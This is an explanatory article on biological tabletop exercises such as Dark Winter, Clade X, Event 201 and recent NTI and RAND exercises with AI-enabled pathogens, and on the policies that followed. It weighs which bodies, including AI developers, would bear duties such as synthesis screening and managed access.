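# Tabletop exercises on AI-enabled biological attacks and the policy responses they produced

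## What a biological tabletop exercise is and how to read its results

A biological tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a fictional outbreak. A research institute or government agency invites a small group, often former officials, scientists and company heads, presents the scenario in stages, and asks them to decide how to respond. The group only discusses its decisions, and the organisers publish an account of the discussion afterwards. Since 2001, governments and institutes have used these exercises to rehearse responses to deliberate attacks, and since 2023 some scenarios have featured a pathogen made with the help of artificial intelligence (AI).

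The older responses to biological attacks are controls on biology and medicine, such as disease surveillance, vaccines and checks on who buys synthetic DNA. Another possible response to AI-enabled attacks is to place duties on the people who build the models. It can be hard to tell whether such duties were foreseen in the exercises, because an after-action report (the organisers' published account of an exercise) mixes the views of several groups.

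### How an exercise runs

*Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic tabletop as one in which the scenario stays fixed while players work through a list of problems. In a more advanced tabletop, the facilitator feeds in messages that the organisers wrote beforehand. Each message changes the situation, and the players' decisions carry over into what follows. FEMA distinguishes both from games, in which two or more teams usually compete under set rules, and from drills, in which people practise a real procedure such as an evacuation. Under the US government's exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), organisers should remind tabletop participants that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". This frees people to speak, but it also means that they face no consequences for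 their choices.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, uses the staged form. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise NTI ran at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. It had three moves. A move is a stage that opens with new facts and ends with discussion or a decision. During the exercise, a fictional virus went from a suspicious local outbreak to a pandemic that killed more than 60 million people. In the last move, the fourteen participants played members of a commission of inquiry and considered courses of action, which are response options chosen by the organisers. They weighed how well each one would work, how feasible it was and how much useful science it would hold back, then recommended adopting it, rejecting it or looking into it further.

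By that point most of the catastrophe had already happened. The organisers took the death toll from an epidemic model in which the vaccine arrived on day 400, so the participants were choosing how to prevent another outbreak rather than how to fight this one.

RAND, a US research organisation, runs shorter exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation. Its scenario was a cyberattack by runaway AI agents, but RAND runs its biological scenario in the same series. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The story has two moves, which RAND calls turns. The courses of action come from the participants' fictional "staffs", though RAND presumably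 writes them. Because the sessions are short and need no preparation, RAND can repeat a scenario with new groups and combine the notetakers' records from every run into one after-action report. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year and said the aim was "not prediction but preparedness".

### Options, preferences and recommendations

An after-action report can contain options that the organisers offered, preferences that the participants expressed, and recommendations written after the exercise. Readers easily confuse these. The 2025 NTI report contains all three, and they differ on managed access, which means giving a powerful tool only to users who meet set criteria. The organisers offered managed access as one of six options, and the participants found it the most promising. The report's main recommendation on managed access was that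 governments, industry and philanthropies support and fund a research agenda to explore it alongside other safeguards. It is therefore accurate to say that the participants favoured managed access, but imprecise to say that NTI's exercise recommended it.

Severance and colleagues also called on governments to set up national institutes for AI safety and security, but none of their six findings records a participant asking for one. They write that their recommendations "do not necessarily reflect the views of the exercise participants". *A Spreading Plague*, by Cameron, Katz and colleagues, reports on an earlier NTI exercise and likewise asks readers not to attribute the organisers' recommendations to the people who took part.

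Other organisers distinguish less clearly between what participants said and their own research. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, ran a simulation in which an AI-engineered pathogen spread around the world, and published the participants' insights "supplemented by FPA's independent research". A takeaway in that report may therefore come from the participants or from FP Analytics' own research.

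Under government doctrine, set out in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, evaluators draft the report, and senior leaders of the participating bodies review and confirm its observations. A meeting then seeks consensus on corrective actions, each with a deadline and an official responsible for it. A think tank such as NTI cannot assign work to a health ministry, so its recommendations have only their authors' backing and are weak evidence of what officials would accept.

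The participants' preferences also need careful interpretation, because people rank the options they are given. All six options in Munich in 2025 concerned the misuse of AI tools for biology, so the absence of any preference for duties on chatbot companies is weak evidence of whether participants wanted such duties. The choice of participants probably matters too. Two of the fourteen came from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and none came from a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Severance and colleagues mostly describe the strength of a view with words such as "several" and "most" rather than counts.

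RAND's questions steer participants toward different answers. RAND asks which capabilities and playbooks they would wish to have in a crisis, and participants playing the US government will tend to name things a government can buy or build. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that participants in their ten biological exercises put better disease surveillance and early warning first. This finding shows what participants thought the government lacked, but not what they would have asked of AI companies if RAND had given them a list of duties to choose from.

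### Two kinds of AI model

The scenarios involve two sorts of AI. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is a general-purpose model trained mainly on text. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the second term and distinguished the risks of the two. Language models can explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language, so they may lower the barriers for people who lack training. Design tools mostly help people who are already skilled, and the fear is that they raise the ceiling of harm, meaning that a capable group could produce something worse than it otherwise would. The same tools also serve vaccine and drug research. Sandbrink expected the two sorts of AI to converge. If people could operate design tools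 through a chatbot, for instance, more of them could cause this greater harm.

He called these risks largely speculative at the time, and the evidence since then is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews that evidence and concludes that AI does help, but mainly with digital tasks. In one randomised study of 153 people, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although the novices made modest gains at intermediate steps. In another study, which tested only computer-based work, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with just the internet. The review also notes that no published study has yet shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish, with experimental confirmation.

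*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments have been too reassuring. The assessments rely heavily on the assumption that attackers need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. Brent and McKelvey argue that language models can put much of the important knowledge into words. The laboratory study doesn't refute them, because it tested novices using models that are now more than a year old.

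Much of policy depends on how this disagreement is resolved. If hands-on work stays difficult, biosecurity chokepoints provide most of the protection. These are steps outside the AI model that an attacker must pass, such as buying synthetic DNA, equipment or laboratory access. If better models make hands-on work easier, the case for imposing duties on developers grows stronger, though the chokepoints would still be worth guarding.

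Language models and biological design tools also differ in who develops them. A small number of companies build the leading language models, at great expense. Design tools come from universities as well as firms, need less computing power and are often free to download. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) argues that rules designed for language models may therefore work less well for design tools. A rule that applies only above a very high threshold of computing power would probably miss most of them.

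### Who bears the duty

The useful question about any measure is therefore who would have to act. Two measures that come up in many exercises show why.

In synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Sandbrink places it at the boundary between the digital and the physical, because a digital design harms nobody until someone turns it into a molecule. Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design is making this screening harder. The duty to screen falls on the DNA company and requires nothing of AI developers.

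Managed access is a developer measure because whoever builds or releases a tool is responsible for controlling access to it. In the version that NTI offered in Munich, users of low-risk tools would only have to register, while users of high-risk tools would have to show an institutional affiliation, scientific credentials and documents about the project.

The table sorts one example for each duty-bearer. The last column applies only to developer measures.

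| Who bears the duty | Example | Voluntary or binding |
|---|---|---|
| Public health bodies | Disease surveillance and early warning, the top need in the exercises of Shenk and colleagues | |
| Laboratories | Following biosecurity norms as a condition of research grants, a suggestion from participants in Severance and colleagues | |
| DNA synthesis firms | Screening of orders and customers, under guidance from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | |
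| Makers of biological design tools | Managed access | Voluntary in NTI's proposals |
| Frontier developers | Testing a model for dangerous biological abilities before release, as Sandbrink proposed | Voluntary when OpenAI ran an early version of such tests on GPT-4 |
| States and attackers | Prosecution, sanctions and export controls, one of the options in Severance and colleagues | |

Proposals labelled "biosecurity" can also place duties on AI developers, which a reader who sorts proposals by label would miss. NTI, a biosecurity organisation, listed managed access as a guardrail in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), before the Munich exercise. When it released *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), it called on tool developers, among others, to let only validated users reach the riskier models. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations,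 which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to the data and AI tools on its own platform and calls the approach "biosecurity-by-design". *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes customer checks for biological AI tools, modelled on those that banks make, and calls them "biosecurity infrastructure".

NTI's recommendation to set up national AI safety institutes places a duty on governments, although it sounds like AI regulation. A developer could carry on as before unless the institute gained some power over it. The word "screening" can also be confusing, because it covers both synthesis screening, which is the DNA company's job, and screening inside a design tool, which is the toolmaker's. Screening inside a design tool was one of the Munich options, and would check the tool's output and refuse or flag a dangerous design.

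It also matters whether a measure for developers is voluntary. Participants in Munich broadly wanted developers to lead through their own norms and best practices, which developers can choose not to adopt. A law could make the same checks on users mandatory, and developers would still be responsible for them. Grant conditions fall in between, because they bind only those who want the money.

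## Dark Winter, 2001, and the laws that followed the anthrax letters

In June 2001, fourteen participants and sixty observers met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise in which smallpox broke out in Oklahoma City. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had the idea for the exercise, and an anti-terrorism institute in Oklahoma City paid for it. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, wrote and ran it with two colleagues from ANSER, a non-profit research institute. The organisers wanted to examine the challenges that senior policymakers would face in a bioterrorist attack, according to *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002), the after-action report by O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby.

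The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page *Dark Winter* lists a cast made up mostly of people who had held high office. Sam Nunn, a former senator who co-founded NTI in 2001, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the heads of the CIA and the FBI, jobs they had once held. Frank Keating, then the governor of Oklahoma, played himself, and five journalists played the press. Nobody on the list came from a vaccine manufacturer or a research laboratory.

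### Three meetings in thirteen days

The exercise had three moves, each a simulated meeting of the National Security Council set in December 2002. The figures below come from the script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001).

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | US vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed and 30 suspected, in 3 states | None reported | 12 million doses |
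| 15 December | 2,000, in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
| 22 December | 16,000, in 25 states | 1,000, of which 200 from the vaccine itself | None |

At the last meeting the players also saw a forecast that the organisers labelled "highly speculative". It showed 30,000 cases by 3 January, 300,000 by 20 January, and 3 million cases with 1 million deaths by 6 February. New vaccine was still at least four weeks away. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) describes players who "watched helplessly" as the epidemic grew.

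The players argued mostly about how to use the limited vaccine supply. The United States had 12 million doses, enough for about one American in 24. Other countries held perhaps 60 million more but had no agreement to share them. On the first night the players chose among three plans, each of which reserved 2.5 million doses for the armed forces. They could vaccinate only patients' contacts and key workers, which the organisers calculated would leave 8.9 million doses. They could vaccinate everyone in the three affected cities and keep some doses for states with new cases, leaving 6.1 million. Or they could vaccinate the three cities and also send doses to every state at once, leaving 1.4 million.

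The organisers left the players' decisions out of the script, so the players' options are better documented than their choices. According to *Dark Winter*, a timeline of the exercise in the newspaper The Vindicator, the president ordered faster vaccine production and the first patients' contacts received vaccine. This response was close to the first option.

The restraint lasted about two days. In the script for the second meeting, political pressure had already led the government to send a million doses to each of the first three states and half a million to each of twelve others. Together with 1.75 million for the military, this took 10.75 million doses from the original 12 million, leaving 1.25 million. Since this happened between meetings, presumably the organisers made these decisions and the players had to accept them.

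### Who had to act

Governments had to make nearly every decision. Federal officials had to decide who would get vaccine, whether to make isolation compulsory, whether to restrict travel between states, and what to tell the public. At the second meeting, the players' fictional deputies recommended compulsory isolation for patients, voluntary home isolation for their contacts, federal travel restrictions, and penalties for spreading dangerous information. A memo to the attorney general discussed measures up to martial law.

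State governments wanted some of the same powers, which caused the sharpest recorded conflict. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*, a summary of the after-action report, describes quarrels between state and federal players over vaccine and isolation. Keating said he and other governors would not let Washington "make our states leper colonies". Nunn doubted that compulsion could work at all, because no federal force could make 300 million people do what they did not want to.

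The Defense Department had to choose between supporting hospitals at home and deploying troops to the Gulf, where Iraqi forces had moved towards Kuwait. Vaccine makers appeared only as suppliers, and in the script three US companies agreed to begin production. At the final meeting, the players had to decide how sure they needed to be of the attacker's identity before retaliating, and how to retaliate.

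Laboratories appeared only in the back story. The players learned in the first briefing that only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Russian, had permission to hold the virus, and that someone could plausibly have diverted it. But none of the options in the script involved changing how laboratories guard dangerous agents. Dark Winter focused on the response after the virus was released, so it tested medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) and the government's power to control movement.

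The organisers' own findings have the same slant. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists five. The most concrete is that American hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, and another concerns the "fault lines" between levels of government.

### What the government did after the letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US postal system. Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, count 22 cases and five deaths. Within four years, the federal government had appropriated almost $30 billion to counter bioterrorism with virtually no analysis of the threat, according to the foreword to arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005).

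Much of the effort went into smallpox vaccine, the shortage at the centre of Dark Winter. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had ordered 40 million doses before the exercise, and the script includes the order, with the first deliveries due in 2004. After the letters, health officials negotiated the purchase of enough vaccine for everyone in the country, as Henry Miller reported in *A Smallpox Shot in the Dark*, where he argued that mass vaccination might be bad medicine. This was far more than the 40 million doses that the CDC's own modellers had concluded should be adequate in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001).

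The vaccination campaign differed in that it meant vaccinating people before any attack. Scientific American described a voluntary plan to reach 10.5 million people in phases. Only about 40,000 civilians took part. The armed forces vaccinated on a larger scale, but after 2003 they limited the vaccine to people going to high-risk areas, according to *The US Military Commitment to Vaccine Development*, which also mentions serious side effects. Dark Winter's players had never faced the choice of whether to vaccinate in advance, because their scenario opened with patients already in hospital, though it did include 200 deaths from the vaccine by the third meeting. Experts still disagreed three years after the exercise, when *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004) set out arguments for and against vaccinating in advance.

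Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act in May 2002, and the president signed it in June. It gave the national medical stockpile a legal basis, funded state and hospital preparedness, and simplified federal quarantine powers. All three issues had come up in Dark Winter. The act also tightened the security of food imports and drinking water, which the exercise had not covered.

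A 1996 law required laboratories to register with the government if they shipped or received certain dangerous agents. The 2002 act extended this requirement to any laboratory that held them, and required security checks on staff with access. These rules are the closest parallel to a duty on AI developers among the measures Congress passed in this period, because they bind people who hold something dangerous before anyone has misused it. Dark Winter had not offered players this option, so a measure's absence from an exercise is poor evidence that a government will never adopt it.

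Unlike Dark Winter, the anthrax letters gave lawmakers a reason to look at laboratories. Leitenberg wrote in 2005 that nobody could yet rule out a connection between the letters and the US biodefence programme. In 2008 the FBI named a scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory as the sender, though he had died before prosecutors could charge him.

### Did the exercise influence policy?

The timing doesn't show whether Dark Winter influenced the laws, because the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came in between. There is some other evidence. Nunn told a House hearing in July 2001 that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency", so Congress heard about Dark Winter before the letters, though it passed no such law that summer. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes soon after September 11 and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the medical school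 magazine of the university the organisers later joined. D. A. Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre, was directing the federal Office of Public Health Preparedness by 2002.

The most direct evidence linking Dark Winter to policy is a Scientific American article, which describes the vaccination plan as partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models and names Dark Winter as the gravest of the scenarios. The article is evidence that the exercise influenced the vaccination campaign, but not that it influenced the Bioterrorism Act.

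Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and the letters contained no smallpox, yet the government set out to vaccinate against smallpox. Something other than the letters must have made officials worry about that disease. It may have been Dark Winter, but it may also have been work already under way. *Smallpox Research Activities* (LeDuc, Damon and colleagues, 2002) describes a federal research programme on the virus that had run for two years and followed the agenda of a 1999 report. The most likely explanation is that the exercise made an existing worry vivid to people who could act on it, and that they got the money because of the letters.

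### How fast smallpox spreads

If the exercise did frighten officials into acting, the accuracy of its numbers matters. They depend heavily on the transmission rate, the average number of people each patient infects. Players learned from the script that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. The forecast of 3 million cases used a slightly lower rate, with cases multiplying by ten in each generation of spread, about every seventeen days.

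Leitenberg objected that the historical average transmission rate was about three. At a rate of ten, he argued, the outbreak would end in disaster whatever the players chose. He also argued that the attackers would have needed abilities far beyond those of any known terrorist group.

Most of the historical record supports his view. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a systematic review of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, found that the first patient infected a median of two people, with a range of 0 to 38. That range helps explain how both sides could appeal to history. A National Academies report states more loosely that a patient seldom infected as many as five others. A Fox News opinion column made the same case against Dark Winter by citing the last natural infection, in 1977, though one patient is weak evidence for an average. That patient had face-to-face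 contact with twelve unvaccinated people, and none of them fell ill.

The organisers argued that past outbreaks are a poor guide to the present. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security takes its figure of 10 to 20 infections from European outbreaks, and adds that smallpox has never struck a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. This is a serious argument, because many people in postwar Europe had been vaccinated and health officials were working to stop each outbreak, so the rates from that period would understate how the virus spreads without those protections. Leitenberg reports that a member of the organisers' group was still defending the rate of ten in the spring of 2004.

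Gani and Leach tried to correct for this in *Transmission potential of smallpox in contemporary populations* (2001). They estimated a rate between 3.5 and 6 from isolated populations before the twentieth century, in which almost nobody was immune. They found similar levels in 30 twentieth-century European outbreaks after allowing for vaccination and for hospital spread, which had doubled early transmission. The organisers were therefore right that the raw averages are too low, but the correction only raises them to about six, well short of ten. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* uses a higher rate, 6.87, and cites an earlier range of 4.52 to 10.1, so ten is at the top of one published range.

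The source of the organisers' figure is also a problem. Ronald Barrett, an anthropologist, traces Dark Winter's key assumptions to a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. That epidemic spread mainly among marginalised Kosovan Albanians who had little access to public health services, and Barrett objects that the exercise ignored these social causes. A transmission rate from that outbreak may not apply to Oklahoma City. A rate of ten is defensible as a worst case, but the players were given an even higher rate as historical fact.

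Dark Winter's forecast starts with about 3,000 first-generation cases. If each patient infects *R* others and nothing slows the spread, the number of new cases three generations later is 3,000 × *R*³.

| People infected by each patient (*R*) | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 6 | 18,000 | 108,000 | 648,000 |
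| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

If each case infects ten people instead of three, there are about 37 times as many new cases after three generations. With about one death for every three cases, as in the organisers' forecast, lowering the rate from ten to three reduces the deaths in that generation from a million to 27,000.

The correction weakens the estimated death toll more than it weakens the case for a vaccine shortage. Meltzer and colleagues found that past campaigns used a median of 2,155 doses for each case of smallpox. At that ratio, 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases. Starting from 3,000 cases, the United States would run out within one more generation even if each patient infected only two others. However, this result depends on the 3,000 starting cases, which are also the organisers' assumption. Meltzer and colleagues started with 100 infected people, each infecting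 three others, and in their example a combination of quarantine and vaccination ended the outbreak after about 4,200 cases. At the same ratio, that would take around 9 million doses, which the country already had.

By January 2005 the organisers had abandoned Dark Winter's infection rate of ten. In Atlantic Storm, their next smallpox exercise, each of the first patients infected three others, and each of those infected only 0.25 on average, according to Leitenberg, who called this a major correction. The change in players was larger. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes a transatlantic summit at which current and former officials from several countries played their own leaders. In Dark Winter, requests from abroad had reached the American players through briefings and memos, and Canada and Mexico had nobody at the table to argue for a share of the vaccine. In Atlantic Storm,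 bulletins brought requests from Turkey, Spain and others to leaders who had their own citizens to protect. The dispute between Oklahoma and Washington over scarce doses became one between countries, with no president above them to settle it, but the exercise was still about dividing up medicine after an attack. Two of the organisers' European advisers had suggested an influenza pandemic instead of a smallpox attack, but the organisers declined.

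## Clade X, 2018, and Event 201, 2019

On 15 May 2018, the Johns Hopkins group ran Clade X, its first exercise of this kind since Atlantic Storm thirteen years earlier. The day-long tabletop, held in a Washington hotel, was about the deliberate release of an engineered virus. Nearly 150 invited guests watched in the room, and anyone else could follow a livestream on Facebook. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, paid for the exercise, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page *Clade X*.

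As in Atlantic Storm, the organisers used a lower infection rate than Dark Winter's. In the slides, published online by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), each patient infects two or three others. One of the organisers wrote in the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018) that the fictional virus was as lethal as SARS and about as contagious as influenza, though it spread more slowly. The epidemic model drew on data from the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the influenza pandemic of 2009, which made the scenario harder to dismiss than Dark Winter's. The scenario did not involve AI.

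### The players and the fictional attackers

Ten people played the US government's leaders, and most had held comparable jobs. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department, played the secretary of state, and Jim Talent, a former senator, played the secretary of defense. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, played the attorney general, and Jeffrey Smith, formerly the CIA's top lawyer, played its director. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, played the health secretary. Julie Gerberding, who then worked for the drug company Merck, played the director of the CDC, and Tom Daschle played the Senate majority leader, both roles they had once held in real life. Susan Brooks, a sitting member of the House of Representatives, also took part.

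Tara O'Toole played the secretary of homeland security and Thomas Inglesby played the national security adviser, according to HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. Both had helped to write Dark Winter. No role at the table represented research laboratories or the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The fictional attackers belonged to A Brighter Dawn, a group worried about overpopulation. It had money, chapters in several countries and no history of violence. The players learned at their second meeting that a splinter faction might have released the virus and that the group had claimed responsibility in a video. The FBI had detained all of the group's known American members except a virus researcher, who was missing. The investigation went slowly, partly because the intelligence and law enforcement agencies had few people who understood biology, and two weeks later nobody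 had found the perpetrators.

### Four meetings

The players met four times to advise a president who never appeared. The exercise had ten policy questions, according to the executive summary that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) prepared as background material. The table gives the main ones, with case numbers and later events from the slides.

| Date in the story | Situation | Questions for the players | What happened next |
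|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Outbreaks in Germany and Venezuela | Suspend air travel from both countries? Send a large medical team to Venezuela? | The president suspended travel for four weeks and sent no medical aid |
| 1 June | More than 5,000 cases and 632 deaths, with 12 cases in the US | How does an apparent biological weapon change the response? Take federal control of a quarantine in Massachusetts? Bring Americans home from affected countries? | The state's governor kept the quarantine going, and officials planned to evacuate nonessential staff and families |
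| 17 June | 34,172 cases and 7,399 deaths | What to do about hospitals that refuse patients? Send troops to help Jordan? | Major medical centres got extra money and training, and a brigade went to Jordan, where many soldiers died of the disease |
| 15 September | About 8.7 million cases and 3.1 million deaths | Who should get the first vaccine? | The exercise ended |

The right-hand column does not reliably show what the players wanted. The travel ban, for instance, was the scriptwriters' decision. HeraldNet reported that the president repeatedly overrode the players' consensus advice for short-term political reasons. The organisers had made the news clips beforehand, and the slides for each meeting already contained the president's decisions from the previous meeting, so presumably the story would have been the same whatever the players advised.

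This also weakens a claim the organisers made afterwards. The World Economic Forum article attributed the catastrophe to a lack of long-term investment rather than to bad choices by the players. The players' choices did not cause the catastrophe, but they hardly could have if the players could not change the plot. A lack of investment may well have been the cause, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the exercise.

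The vaccine question was the most like Dark Winter. One option was to start with the 29.5 million people in essential jobs, such as health workers, soldiers and the police. Another was to start with the 85 million people most likely to benefit, including the old, the very young and pregnant women. The third was a lottery. The manufacturer expected to begin with 5 million doses a month, and at that rate giving one dose to each person would take six months for the first group and seventeen for the second. According to the same briefing, there could be enough vaccine for 80% of Americans within six to nine months, so production would have had to grow quickly.

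The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed to prevent or reduce* (2018) put the exercise's final toll at 150 million deaths within a year, 15 million of them American. Headlines in the Daily Mail, The Week and Fox News gave 900 million, a figure that doesn't appear in the Center's announcement.

Even the official toll looks odd beside the September briefing. The United States then had 3,543 of the world's 3.1 million deaths, or about one in 880. About 6% of its confirmed patients had died, compared with more than a third worldwide. By the end, it had one in ten of the world's deaths, with little more than 4% of the world's population. A late American wave might explain some of the increase in its share. The toll is better read as a premise of the scenario than as an estimate of what such a virus would do.

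### Six recommendations, written in advance

The organisers ended the day by presenting six policy goals. These were already in the slides rather than drawn from the discussion, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had set them out at length in a background paper for the exercise, *Implications of Clade X for National Policy* (2022). A month before the exercise, when the Center announced the players (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018), it distinguished their discussions from "the Center's own recommendations" and promised to publish the main points of the unscripted discussion later.

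The Center addressed all six goals to the United States, so the federal government is formally responsible for each. Other bodies would have to do much of the work, and the middle column below is a judgement about which ones.

| Goal | Who would have to act | Related problem in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Make vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months | Federal funders and drug companies | No vaccine for at least a year |
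| A strong global health security system | National governments and international health bodies | Poor disease surveillance in many countries |
| A robust national public health system | Federal, state and local health agencies | Growing outbreaks across the country |
| A national plan for using all healthcare assets in a catastrophe | Federal government and hospitals | Hospitals refusing to take patients |
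| An international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks | Governments, and through them research funders and laboratories | An engineered virus |
| A national security community ready for infectious disease | Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies | Investigators with little biological expertise |

Five of the six deal with coping with an outbreak, although better intelligence might also prevent one. Private bodies appear mainly as capacity the government would like to use. When hospitals turned patients away, the players came closest to discussing whether to compel a private business, since most American hospitals are privately owned and the federal government has limited authority over how they operate.

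The Center took Clade X to congressional staff, to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention and to the CDC in the summer and autumn of 2018. In January 2019 a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank where the idea for Dark Winter started, ran the exercise again. The players included three members of Congress and two senior administration officials, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019). The goals therefore reached people who could have acted on them, but this does not show that they did.

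### The recommendation on dangerous research

The fifth goal is the most relevant to AI developers because it is the only one that addresses the source of a dangerous capability. Some research deliberately makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, and someone could misuse the results or the organism itself. Governments that restrain this research act before an outbreak, as they would by requiring AI companies to test or restrict models before release.

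The goal is weak as written, though. The Center asked the United States to "implement an international strategy for addressing research that increases pandemic risks", and "addressing" could cover anything from a code of conduct to a ban. No laboratory would have had to do anything until the government turned the strategy into rules. The players also did not weigh this goal. Every question in the slides concerns the response to a virus that is already spreading, so Clade X provides no evidence on whether former officials would have supported limits on research.

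The Center's leaders made their views clearer in 2023, when they responded as individuals to a federal request for comments on research oversight. In the text posted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023), they wrote that the main aim is to reduce the risk that someone creates and releases a new organism with pandemic potential, by accident or on purpose, "while not unnecessarily impeding science". They also warned that such research might add to the risk of a pandemic if governments regulated it too little. This is plainly an argument for regulating the source of the risk, but it came five years after Clade X and doesn't prove that the organisers held the same view in 2018.

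Clade X and Event 201 added to an existing debate about pathogen research. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces American oversight of this research to a dispute over work published in 2012. The policies he reviews apply to government-funded research.

The newest policy, which the US government published in July 2026, is stricter but still works through funding. It bans federal money for the riskiest life sciences research and replaces a 2024 policy that had provided for oversight. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the federal health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), summarizes the policy. The full text (ASPR, 2026) also covers work abroad, stating that research which makes pathogens significantly more dangerous should have no support "domestically or internationally".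 The policy goes further than the fifth goal because it is a firm prohibition, but it also falls short of that goal because it is a US policy with no agreement among countries behind it. It implements a presidential order, and nothing in it connects it to Clade X.

It is scheduled to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today (2026), which also reports objections from infectious disease and biosafety experts who fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, the fifth goal conflicts with the first, since making vaccines quickly depends partly on knowing how dangerous pathogens behave.

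Such a rule probably would not have stopped A Brighter Dawn directly, because the group worked in secret and had its own money, so the threat of losing a federal grant would not have deterred it. The rule could still have helped indirectly by reducing the amount of dangerous knowledge available to such a group. A similar condition on government grants would reach some university teams that build biological design tools, but it would have little effect on a frontier developer funded by investors.

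### Event 201 and its requests to companies

On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201, a shorter exercise lasting less than four hours, at a New York hotel with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Its fictional pandemic was caused by a coronavirus that had passed naturally from animals to people, so the scenario involved no attacker or laboratory. In the organisers' text, reposted on RallyPoint as *The Event 201 scenario*, the disease keeps spreading until there is an effective vaccine or 80 to 90% of the world's population has been exposed.

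The three hosts then issued joint recommendations that gave private firms a much larger role than Clade X's had. The hosts wanted governments to identify the companies whose logistics, distribution networks and social media platforms they would need in the next pandemic, and to reach agreements with those companies beforehand. They asked transport companies to help keep travel and trade going, and business leaders to lobby for more spending on preparedness. They also asked media companies to commit to prioritizing authoritative messages and suppressing false ones, with the help of technology.

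The hosts said what companies "should" do and proposed no penalties for those that declined, so none of this amounted to regulation. The agreements made in advance would have come closest to a binding duty, but only for firms that chose to sign. The requests to technology companies concerned what people would read during an outbreak, not whether a company's product could help cause one. Event 201 is therefore a precedent for asking technology firms to help with a response, but not for holding developers responsible for a source of risk.

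Within three months a real coronavirus was spreading, and people online began to claim that the organisers had predicted the pandemic or even planned it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in January 2020 that it had made no prediction, and that the inputs for its fictional virus did not resemble those of the new one. The suspicion has persisted despite the reply, and any realistic exercise can attract it. Even the Center's page on Clade X, an exercise about a different kind of virus, now opens with a notice that the scenario and the modelling inputs were fictional.

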